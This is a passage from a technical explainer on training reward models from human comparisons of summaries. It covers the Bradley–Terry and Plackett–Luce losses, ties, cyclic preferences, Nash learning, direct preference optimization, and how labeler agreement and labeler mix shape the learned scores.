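For summaries, the larger sets would still save reading. If a post has 500 tokens and each summary has 50, a labeler reads about 2.7 million tokens for the sets of 16 and 4.9 million for the pairs. Picking the best of 16 summaries also ranks it above each of the other 15, but this method keeps only one of those 15 comparisons. Keeping all of them, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their three, would make better use of the labeler's time.

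The quality of the candidates matters as well as their number. The analysis predicts that a reward model learns a larger difference between two responses when more of the candidates fall between them in quality. In an experiment on harmful responses, adding more low-scoring candidates improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. Uniformly polished summaries might likewise be poor training data for teaching a reward model to tell a misleading summary from an acceptable one. The 2020 comparisons included summaries from early models, human references and later policies, so they probably covered a wide range of quality, although nobody had planned this.

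## How does a choice become a training signal?

Researchers train a reward model to predict which summary a labeler will choose. The model gives each summary a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Training changes the scores more when the labeler's choice had a low predicted probability. This works well if one number per summary can explain people's choices. If it can't, training finds the scores that best fit the choices, and these can depend on which summaries the labelers compared. Direct preference optimization uses the same formula to train the summarizer without a separate reward model.

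### From a stored choice to a score

In the 2020 study, each training example consists of a post, two summaries and a number that shows which one the labeler picked.

The reward model reads the post with one summary at a time. Like the language model it started from, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, called features. The smaller reward model of the 2020 study has 2,048 of them and the larger one 4,096. Its new final layer multiplies each feature f by a weight w and adds up the results to get the summary's score, r:

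r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Liu and colleagues point out that fitting only these weights would be logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the difference between the two summaries' features. In practice, researchers also train the rest of the network, so the features become more useful for judging summaries.

The weights start out random, and Stiennon and colleagues found that the starting values and the order of the examples affected the result. They therefore tried 3 to 10 random starts and kept the reward model that did best on held-out comparisons. They went through the data once, 64 comparisons at a time, which comes to about 1,000 updates for the last reward model.

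### The Bradley–Terry model

In a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, every item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. If A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, A wins two times out of three. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Because a reward model's scores can be negative, the exponential of the score serves as the strength:

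P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and large positive differences give probabilities close to 1. The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

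loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the comparison-trained model's summary of the beach post (A) at 1.2 and the imitation model's summary (B) at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer A with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69. The table shows what happens after each possible choice. The push on a score is the direction and strength with which training moves it, and its strength is 1 minus the predicted probability of the labeler's actual choice.

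| | Labeler chose A | Labeler chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of that choice | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Push on A's score | +0.31 | −0.69 |
| Push on B's score | −0.31 | +0.69 |

If training moved the scores directly, by a tenth of each push, choosing A would change them to about 1.23 and 0.37 and raise the predicted probability of A from 0.69 to 0.70. Choosing B would change them to 1.13 and 0.47 and lower the probability to 0.66. In practice, training changes the network's weights. The network uses the same weights to score every summary, so one labeler's choice about a beach trip can slightly change the score of a summary about fleas.

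The pushes balance when the predicted probability of choosing A matches the share of labelers who choose it. If the predicted probability is 0.69 and 69 out of 100 labelers choose A, their choices widen the gap with a total push of 69 × 0.31, and the other 31 choices narrow it by the same amount, 31 × 0.69. For the wedding-dress summaries, where four labelers chose A and three chose B, the pushes balance when the gap is ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

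A unanimous vote has no such balancing point, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. At a gap of 3 the loss is 0.05, and at 5 it is 0.007. Since most comparisons in the 2020 study had only one labeler, nearly every pair looks unanimous. The gaps stay moderate because the same weights must also fit other labelers' choices between similar summaries. Training also ends before the network can memorize individual answers. Ziegler and colleagues likewise trained on their data only once to avoid such overfitting.

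### What the scores can and can't show

Adding 5 to both scores in the beach example leaves the gap at 0.8, so the loss stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a different constant to the scores for each post changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under the KL penalty. The policy doesn't control which post it summarizes, so adding the same amount to the score of every summary of a post doesn't favor one summary over another.

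The 2020 study sets zero at the average score of the reference summaries and uses that same zero point for every post, so a single reference summary can still score well above or below zero. The zero point doesn't affect which policy is best, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that it can affect how smoothly reinforcement learning finds that policy. Large differences in reward between posts make the training signal noisier.

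Labelers only compare summaries of the same post, so their choices don't directly show how a summary of one post compares with a summary of another. If a summary of a post about the beach scores 2 and a summary of a post about fleas scores 1, the first summary may be better, or the network may just give higher scores to summaries of beach posts. The network uses the same weights for every post, which probably makes scores roughly comparable across posts, but no labeler has checked this.

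Stiennon and colleagues relied on a comparison of this kind when they used the reward model to check whether the reference summaries they had removed from the supervised training data were worse than the rest. The removed summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which the researchers interpret as about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. That conversion is right for two summaries of the same post, since exp(0.5) is about 1.6. But the removed summaries belong to different posts from those that remained, so the figure is less certain than it looks.

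The size of the gaps matters as well, because the KL penalty has to compete with them. The policy's full reward is:

R = r − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the supervised baseline)

Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model repeatedly while the policy was learning, so they rescaled its scores each time to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's summaries. Without rescaling, less consistent labelers would produce smaller gaps between scores, and the policy would stay closer to the original model at the same β.

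### Confidence and ties

The loss in the 2020 study does not use the nine-point confidence marks, so a hesitant choice of A has the same effect as a certain one. The researchers used the marks to test reward models instead. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which they expected to agree with that labeler 80% of the time, and they used only comparisons above that level to decide which reward model to keep.

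Confidence could enter the loss as a target probability p:

loss = −p · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

If a hesitant choice of A counts as p = 0.6, the loss for that pair is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training no longer widens the gap without limit. But researchers would have to decide what probability each mark on the confidence scale stands for, and labelers use such scales differently, as they do with ratings.

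Setting p to 0.5 handles ties. When the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, a tie pushes them towards each other, with a gradient of size 0.19 on each. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017 for video clips that people called equally good, and dropped pairs that people said they couldn't compare. Keeping ties preserves evidence that two items are about equally good, though dropping them would be simpler.

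A tie can also be a third outcome with its own probability. In one standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a tie is the square root of the product of the two items' strengths, times a constant that researchers fit to the data. For the beach summaries, a constant of 1 gives a 47% chance that A wins, a 32% chance of a tie and a 21% chance that B wins. Ties become less likely as the gap in strength grows, which seems right for most summaries. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, to comparisons that include ties.

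### Four summaries or a full ranking

The 2019 study needed a loss for the choice of the best of four. Ziegler and colleagues used the same idea of shares of strength:

loss = −log { exp(r(chosen)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))] }

(The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make it a quantity to maximize.) Suppose two more summaries of the beach post, C and D, score 0 and −0.6.

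| Summary | Score | Probability of being chosen | Push if the labeler chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.52 | +0.48 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| D | −0.6 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

A single choice changes all four scores, and it lowers B's the most because B had the highest score of the summaries not chosen. A is still 2.2 times as likely as B to be chosen, the same ratio as when the labeler saw only those two.

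That last property is a problem when some of the summaries are nearly identical. If a labeler sees A, B and a close copy of A, the formula lowers B's chance of winning from 31% to 18%. But someone who prefers B to A will probably also prefer it to the copy, so the true figure should stay near 31%. In the 2019 study, all four summaries often came from the same model, so close copies may have been fairly common.

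The Plackett–Luce model treats a full ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of four summaries, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. For the ranking A, B, C, D, the scores in the table give 0.52 × 0.49 × 0.65, or about 0.17, compared with 0.04 for a random guess among the 24 possible orders.

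InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into pairs and applied the two-way loss to every pair. The reward model overfitted when they shuffled these pairs with pairs from other prompts, so they kept all pairs from one ranking in the same update. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically. If people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, then with enough data both approaches find the right scores, but using the whole ranking gives more precise estimates.

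Scores that are accurate on average don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which always picking the highest-scoring response keeps giving poor results no matter how many comparisons are collected, because a response that labelers rarely saw can have a score that is far too high. In their analysis, lowering the scores of rarely seen responses solves the problem. Inflated scores of this kind are one way to understand over-optimization.

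### When one scale doesn't fit

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices reflect one underlying scale, and it treats disagreement between people as noise. The amount of noise can depend only on the gap between two summaries' scores on that scale, and these gaps must add up. If 69% of people prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, each gap is 0.8. The gap between A and C is then 1.6, so the model must predict that 83% prefer A to C.

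People can be very consistent about a small difference if it is easy to see, so noise doesn't depend only on how much better one summary is. In the 2020 study's test with minimal edits, people preferred the edited summary 84% of the time. This corresponds to a gap of about 1.7, twice the gap in the beach example. When such choices are used for training, the policy gets a large reward for a small improvement.

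Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of labelers rank three summaries A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every labeler is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

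*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) presents a statistical model of this kind of majority vote. Each item gets a score on several scales, and the item that scores higher on most of them wins the comparison. With three scales, the model can reproduce any set of win probabilities among three items. The scales could also represent one labeler's judgments of accuracy, coverage and concision, so a single person's choices might form a cycle too.

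Suppose two-thirds of people prefer summary A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the best-fitting scores put A above B and B above C by ln 2 each, or about 0.69. The model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although only a third do.

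Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that, in general, training fits the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's real choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the real probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model, training recovers them. If they don't, the scores depend partly on how often labelers saw each pair.

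The researchers tested this with simulated choices. In one version, the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model. In the other, the researchers altered the probabilities so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near the same target in both versions. The predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average in the first version and 6.6 in the second. More data reduced both errors, but it can't remove the part of the second error that comes from using the wrong model.

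Pukdee and colleagues also say that the data are guaranteed to fit the model well if the winning and losing summaries for a given post are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The data can fit the model even if the summaries aren't independent. But when a labeler makes the better summary by editing the worse one, the two are closely related, which the researchers consider a warning sign. This is another reason to treat edited pairs differently from ordinary comparisons.

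Even when the model fits, the comparisons have to connect the summaries. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, their choices don't directly show how A compares with C. Pukdee and colleagues measured how well the comparisons in four datasets covered the differences that mattered in a test on general chatbot responses. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset.

| Training data | Average gap between scores | Coverage of the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
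|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller gaps, apparently because it had better coverage. UltraFeedback did best, with large gaps and fairly good coverage, but the test prompts also came from UltraFeedback. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations, and coverage doesn't explain why UltraFeedback beat SHP.

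### Comparing two summaries without scoring them

A network can take both summaries as input and predict which one people prefer, without giving either a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) calls this a preference model. Such a model can represent cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Given enough data, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other pairs labelers saw. With limited data, it can be wrong about unfamiliar summaries.

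When preferences form a cycle, no summary is best, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy whose summaries people prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If the three groups of labelers are equally large, this policy produces each of A, B and C a third of the time.

Changing the group sizes slightly shows how the equilibrium policy differs from one that only maximizes a reward model's score. Suppose 30% of people rank the summaries A, B, C, and the other two groups have 35% each. If labelers compare every pair equally often, C gets a slightly higher score than A or B. A policy that only maximized the score would therefore always write C, although 65% of people prefer B to C. The equilibrium policy writes A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%.

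Munos and colleagues give a similar example to argue that their method better reflects a diverse population. But the KL penalty makes the contrast less extreme. With the penalty strength used in the 2020 study and a baseline that wrote each summary equally often, the best policy would write C about 75% of the time, B 20% and A 5%. Writing summaries at random also doesn't give each group the one it wants, because each reader still gets only one.

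To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues have the policy write one summary and an opponent write another, then use the predicted probability that the policy's summary wins as the reward. They tried several opponents on the TL;DR dataset, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version used an opponent that was mostly the current policy with some of the supervised baseline mixed in. It beat a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 60% of the time. Other versions did about as well as the ordinary policy or worse, and one that trained only against the supervised baseline won 15% of the time. The researchers say the experiment wasn't meant to show that their approach is better, since the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality.

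Other methods keep the convenience of processing each summary separately but replace its score with several numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a general preference model that works this way, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains how it allows cycles. In a simple version with two numbers per summary, the gap is:

gap(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the gap, as it should. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87), three points evenly spaced around a circle. The gap is then 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so the first summary in each of these pairs wins about 70% of the time.

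Experiments in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* confirm that this approach can learn cyclic preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can't. But the experiments used data built to contain cycles. Any ranking of three items in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so a Bradley–Terry model was certain to do badly. The experiments don't show how often people's choices between summaries form cycles.

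Cycles may also be only a small part of people's preferences. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits a set of preferences into a part that a ranking can explain and a part made up of cycles, then looks for the few cycles that matter most. Researchers could use a similar method to check whether a single score is good enough before replacing it.

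Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a third approach, which starts with one response and repeatedly moves to another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. They prove that this approach, the Nash approach and ordinary reward-based training all produce the same policy when a single score explains the preferences. When a score explains the preferences almost completely, their approach and the Nash approach make nearly the same small correction to the reward-based policy, and most of the correction comes within two rounds of training. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a reward model loses little when preference cycles are weak.

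Allowing cycles also means giving up a mathematical guarantee. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, every local minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck at a worse one. Makhijani and Ugander proved that no model of a fixed form can both have this property and represent cycles. This matters less for modern reward models, because training a whole network already gives up the guarantee.

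Other researchers keep the single score but change how the model produces it. In *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own criteria and an assessment of each response before giving a score. Training still uses only pairs. An assessment of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is higher than the rejected response's average score, and an assessment of the rejected response earns one if its score is lower than the preferred response's average.

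Jian and colleagues trained this model and a Bradley–Terry model on the same data, starting from the same Qwen3 language models. They then tested both on two sets of response pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, written assessments | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reward training | 81.9 | 73.2 |
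| Qwen3-14B, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, written assessments | 87.2 | 80.3 |

The Bradley–Terry models did better on RewardBench but slightly worse on RM-Bench than models with no reward training. In another test, the 8-billion-parameter versions each picked the best of eight responses from a small language model. The responses chosen through written assessments beat a reference model 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley–Terry model's picks. With responses from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the two were nearly equal. Cycles can't explain these differences, since both approaches give one score per response. The differences may come from the extra reasoning, which also requires more computation for each score.

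### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs, relies on a known formula for the best policy under the KL penalty:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a summary of a given post, π₀(y) is its probability under the supervised baseline, and π(y) is its probability under the best policy. The formula raises the probability of summaries with high scores, and a smaller β allows larger changes. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it is impractical to calculate because it requires a sum over every possible summary.

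Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the score in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z

Z is the same for every summary of the post, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Every quantity in this loss is easy to compute. The policy acts as its own reward model, scoring a summary by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the baseline. Training raises the probability of the chosen summary and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward model training, the adjustment is larger when the current scores favour the rejected summary. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

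With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.8 means that the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 3,000 times higher under the policy than under the baseline, since exp(0.8/0.1) is about 2,981. In a 40-token summary, a change of about 22% per token is enough to produce this difference.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the TL;DR dataset by training GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the human comparisons from the 2020 study. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained with a reward model and PPO. PPO's results also got much worse with more random sampling, while DPO's were more stable.

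When people compared summaries from the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 judgments, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so DPO was probably better here, though perhaps not by much. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which one better summarized the important points, and 54% when also asked which was more concise.

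On CNN/DM news articles, without further training, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. Both results are poor, but they suggest DPO's advantage wasn't limited to Reddit posts. The experiments compared one implementation of each method, and Swamy and colleagues later explained why training a reward model first can still do better. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumptions, so skipping the reward model doesn't help when people's preferences form a cycle.

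## How often do people agree, and does disagreement matter?

In the 2020 study, two people comparing the same summaries picked the same one roughly 70–75% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, some from pairs that are nearly equal, and some from lasting differences in taste. Asking three people about one pair gives a more reliable answer for that pair, but collecting one answer on each of three pairs probably improves a reward model more. The trained reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler does, but it learns a blend of the labelers' tastes, weighted toward those who labeled the most pairs.

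### Agreement in 2019 and 2020

When both summaries came from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, labelers in the 2020 study matched researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers matched each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference could be chance, and it could also reflect selection, because Stiennon and colleagues had kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough in training. Over the whole training data, labelers matched each other 72% of the time and researchers an estimated 73%.

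Agreement depends heavily on the pair of summaries. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries were random samples from one policy trained by reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when one was a reference summary and the other came from a supervised baseline. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. The rates of agreement with researchers exclude cases where either person was indifferent, so they probably miss some of the closest pairs.

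The 2019 agreement figures are much lower, partly because labelers chose the best of four texts, where guessing gives 25%. Ziegler and colleagues had two researchers answer each of 100 questions that five labelers had also answered. On Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time, but researchers and labelers agreed only 38% of the time. The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its table, which includes standard errors, gives 46% as the agreement between labelers and is probably right.

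A rough way to compare the studies is to adjust for chance:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

This is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The 2020 figures below all come from pairs written by the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline.

| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | Adjusted | 2020, better of two | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
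| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |

Researchers agreed with each other about as often in both studies, so the task was probably not much easier in 2020. Agreement between labelers and researchers changed much more. In 2019, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect if many of them used the same shortcut, such as favouring copied sentences. Agreement among labelers is therefore weak evidence that their choices are good.

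### Carelessness, close calls and taste

A labeler who overlooks the false claim that fleas are resistant to Comfortis has been careless, and a second look would fix the mistake. Labelers split four to three on the wedding-dress summaries, which are a close call because each has a different fault and careful people weigh the faults differently. A labeler who nearly always prefers the shorter summary has a different taste, and will probably give the same answer next week.

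Extra votes on a pair of summaries cancel out careless mistakes as long as people make different ones. If the summaries are about equally good, extra votes show that, but there may be no right answer to recover. If people disagree because their tastes differ, extra votes only show which taste is more common.

In the 2020 figures, researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can correct a misreading more easily than it can change someone's taste, so many of their initial disagreements probably came from details that one of them had missed. But colleagues also defer to each other, and researchers on one project may have more similar tastes than labelers do.

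Similar summaries seem to be hard to compare even when one is better. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 177,467 comparisons from the 2020 study's public files in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, and estimated each summary's quality from all the comparisons on the same post. When both summaries came from the same policy, labelers reported less confidence than the estimated gap in quality would predict. The researchers mainly tested whether choices between such summaries are more decisive than a single score implies, but the result was inconclusive.

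One person's answers can also vary. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to be consistent themselves when every summary had some fault. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state during the work systematically distort their choices. For example, if a labeler starts to favour short summaries when tired, the data will seem to show a preference that the labeler doesn't have when rested.

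### Three votes on one pair

On the part of the training data with enough repeated labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that one labeler matched the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three matched them 77% of the time. If labelers made independent mistakes and every pair were equally hard, the majority should do better than that. With p = 0.72:

P(majority matches) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.37 + 0.44 = 0.81

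One explanation for the missing 4 points is that some pairs are much harder than others. If labelers matched the researchers on 90% of the easy half and 54% of the hard half, the average would still be 72%. A majority vote of three labelers would match on 97% of the easy half but only 56% of the hard half, or 77% overall.

The researchers' own inconsistency could also explain the shortfall. If everyone makes independent errors around a shared view, and two researchers agree 73% of the time, then the majority of three labelers should match a researcher about 78% of the time, because the researcher is sometimes wrong. Shared habits among labelers would also lower agreement, since three people who like long summaries will tend to disagree with a researcher who doesn't.

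Chance may also account for some of the gap, because the 77% has no reported margin of error. On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline, groups of at least three labelers matched researchers 84% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the labelers' votes had been independent, the rate would have been at least 87%. Both results fall short, which suggests that extra votes can't remove all of the disagreement.

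The team still usually bought one label per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. A calculation shows why this makes sense. An answer that matches the researchers with probability p provides this much information about their choice:

information = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A single labeler's answer provides 0.14 bits of information at 72% agreement, and a majority answer provides 0.22 bits at 77%. The majority answer is therefore about one and a half times as informative, but it requires three labelers' answers. Using those three answers on different pairs also gives the reward model more summaries to train on. Good answers on other posts reduce the effect of a careless mistake on one, but judging more pairs does not reduce the effect of tastes that most labelers share.

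Keeping only the majority vote on a pair of summaries discards how close the vote was. Training on the share of votes each summary received would preserve this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority votes, and tests models that predict a standard deviation along with each score.

### Keeping the doubtful labels

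Stiennon and colleagues found that cleaning their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence choices were less useful than high-confidence ones but still better to keep than to drop. Leaving out the labelers with the poorest agreement rates didn't help either.

By the same formula, a choice that matches the researchers 65% of the time provides about a sixth as much information as one that matches 85% of the time. That is still some information, and the team had already paid for it. Low-confidence choices also tend to involve similar summaries, which a reward model must learn to tell apart as the policy improves. The team had already dismissed its weakest labelers, so the remaining ones may have been accurate enough that removing them would not help.

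That last point may explain why *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the opposite. Its reward models improved substantially when trained on verified preferences collected under clear guidelines. The project was checking preferences gathered "in-the-wild", which leave more to correct than choices from closely supervised labelers. The paper still concludes that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

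A gentler option than dropping a labeler is to estimate how consistent each one is. Bakshi and colleagues did this by multiplying the gap in quality by a number s for each labeler:

P(labeler chooses A) = σ(s · (quality of A − quality of B))

When a labeler often answers at random, s is close to 0, so their choices have little effect on the estimated qualities. A low s, like a low agreement rate, can mean either that a labeler is careless or that they are careful but have unusual tastes.

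### Easy and hard pairs as training data

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether a reward model should learn from pairs on which people agree. From the 2020 study, they took comparisons that more than one person had judged. People split 11 to 11 on one pair, about a road trip across the US. Both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the second also asks for the best route.

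Another pair is about someone dating a married man. One summary says that he still lives with his wife and adds a confusing sentence about what friends see. The other explains that he has separated from her but still lives with her, and that none of the writer's friends support the relationship. All 22 people chose the second.

The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs.

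The mixed set gave the most accurate model, with the random set close behind. The low-agreement set was clearly the worst, which is unsurprising because the recorded winner of an 11–11 vote is arbitrary. The high-agreement set did fairly well but was not the best. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that pairs with an obvious winner can teach a model superficial signs of quality.

They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

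| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the mixed set was best at predicting people's choices and did best on coherence and relevance, but it did poorly on factual consistency, where the model trained on the high-agreement set did best. People may agree most readily when one summary contains an obvious falsehood, which would make high-agreement pairs useful for training a model to recognize accurate summaries, but the experiment didn't test this.

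Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. However, they scored the summaries with ROUGE, which is a poor guide to what people prefer.

The evidence for deliberately mixing easy and hard pairs is weak, because the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed one and the standard error on 1,267 test pairs is more than 1 percentage point. The evidence against selecting only high-agreement pairs is stronger, and it is consistent with the failure of filtering in the 2020 study. The researchers propose generating and labeling easy pairs automatically so that people can spend their time on the hard ones.

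### How close a reward model comes to a labeler

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is three doublings, adds about 3.3 points. Another 3.3 points would take about 512,000 comparisons if the trend continued.

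Based on this result, collecting three votes per pair on the same budget would leave a third as many pairs and lose roughly 1.7 points. Cleaner labels would have to make up for that loss, and the study didn't test whether they could.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched a labeler's choice about as often as another labeler did. A group of at least three labelers matched it more often, although the standard errors for the groups are 2 to 8 points.

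| Summaries compared | Another labeler | Reward model | Group of labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised baseline | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised baseline | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Reddit, 6.7B comparison-trained policy | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| News, 6.7B model trained on highlights | 66.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% |

Against researchers on the first kind of pair, the reward model (78.0%) and a single labeler (77.7%) were practically equal.

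Because labelers disagree, even a perfect model couldn't get near 100% accuracy. If two labelers agree 72% of the time, a model that always picked the more popular summary would match a single labeler between 72% and 83% of the time. It would reach 83% if every pair were equally hard, and 72% if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A model with 70% accuracy could therefore have between about 2 and 13 points of room for improvement.

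### Whose taste the model learns

Twenty-one labelers answered the 2020 study's survey. Of these, 62% were women, 43% identified as white and 24% as Southeast Asian. Two thirds were under 40, and none was 60 or older. The survey may not represent all the labelers well, because *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 annotators in the released comparisons.

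Labelers also did unequal amounts of work. According to *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), the five busiest labelers each made at least 5,373 comparisons in the public training files. Together they made more than a quarter of the roughly 93,000 comparisons in those files. For pairs from supervised models, the statistics in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) show that the 10 busiest labelers made 61% of the choices made by the 40 busiest. A survey that counts every labeler once therefore gives little information about whose choices shaped the reward model.

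Hiring a different group would change many individual labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied pairs of chatbot responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six chatbots in the same order, partly because there were so few. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots, the ranking would change in at least one place 86% of the time.

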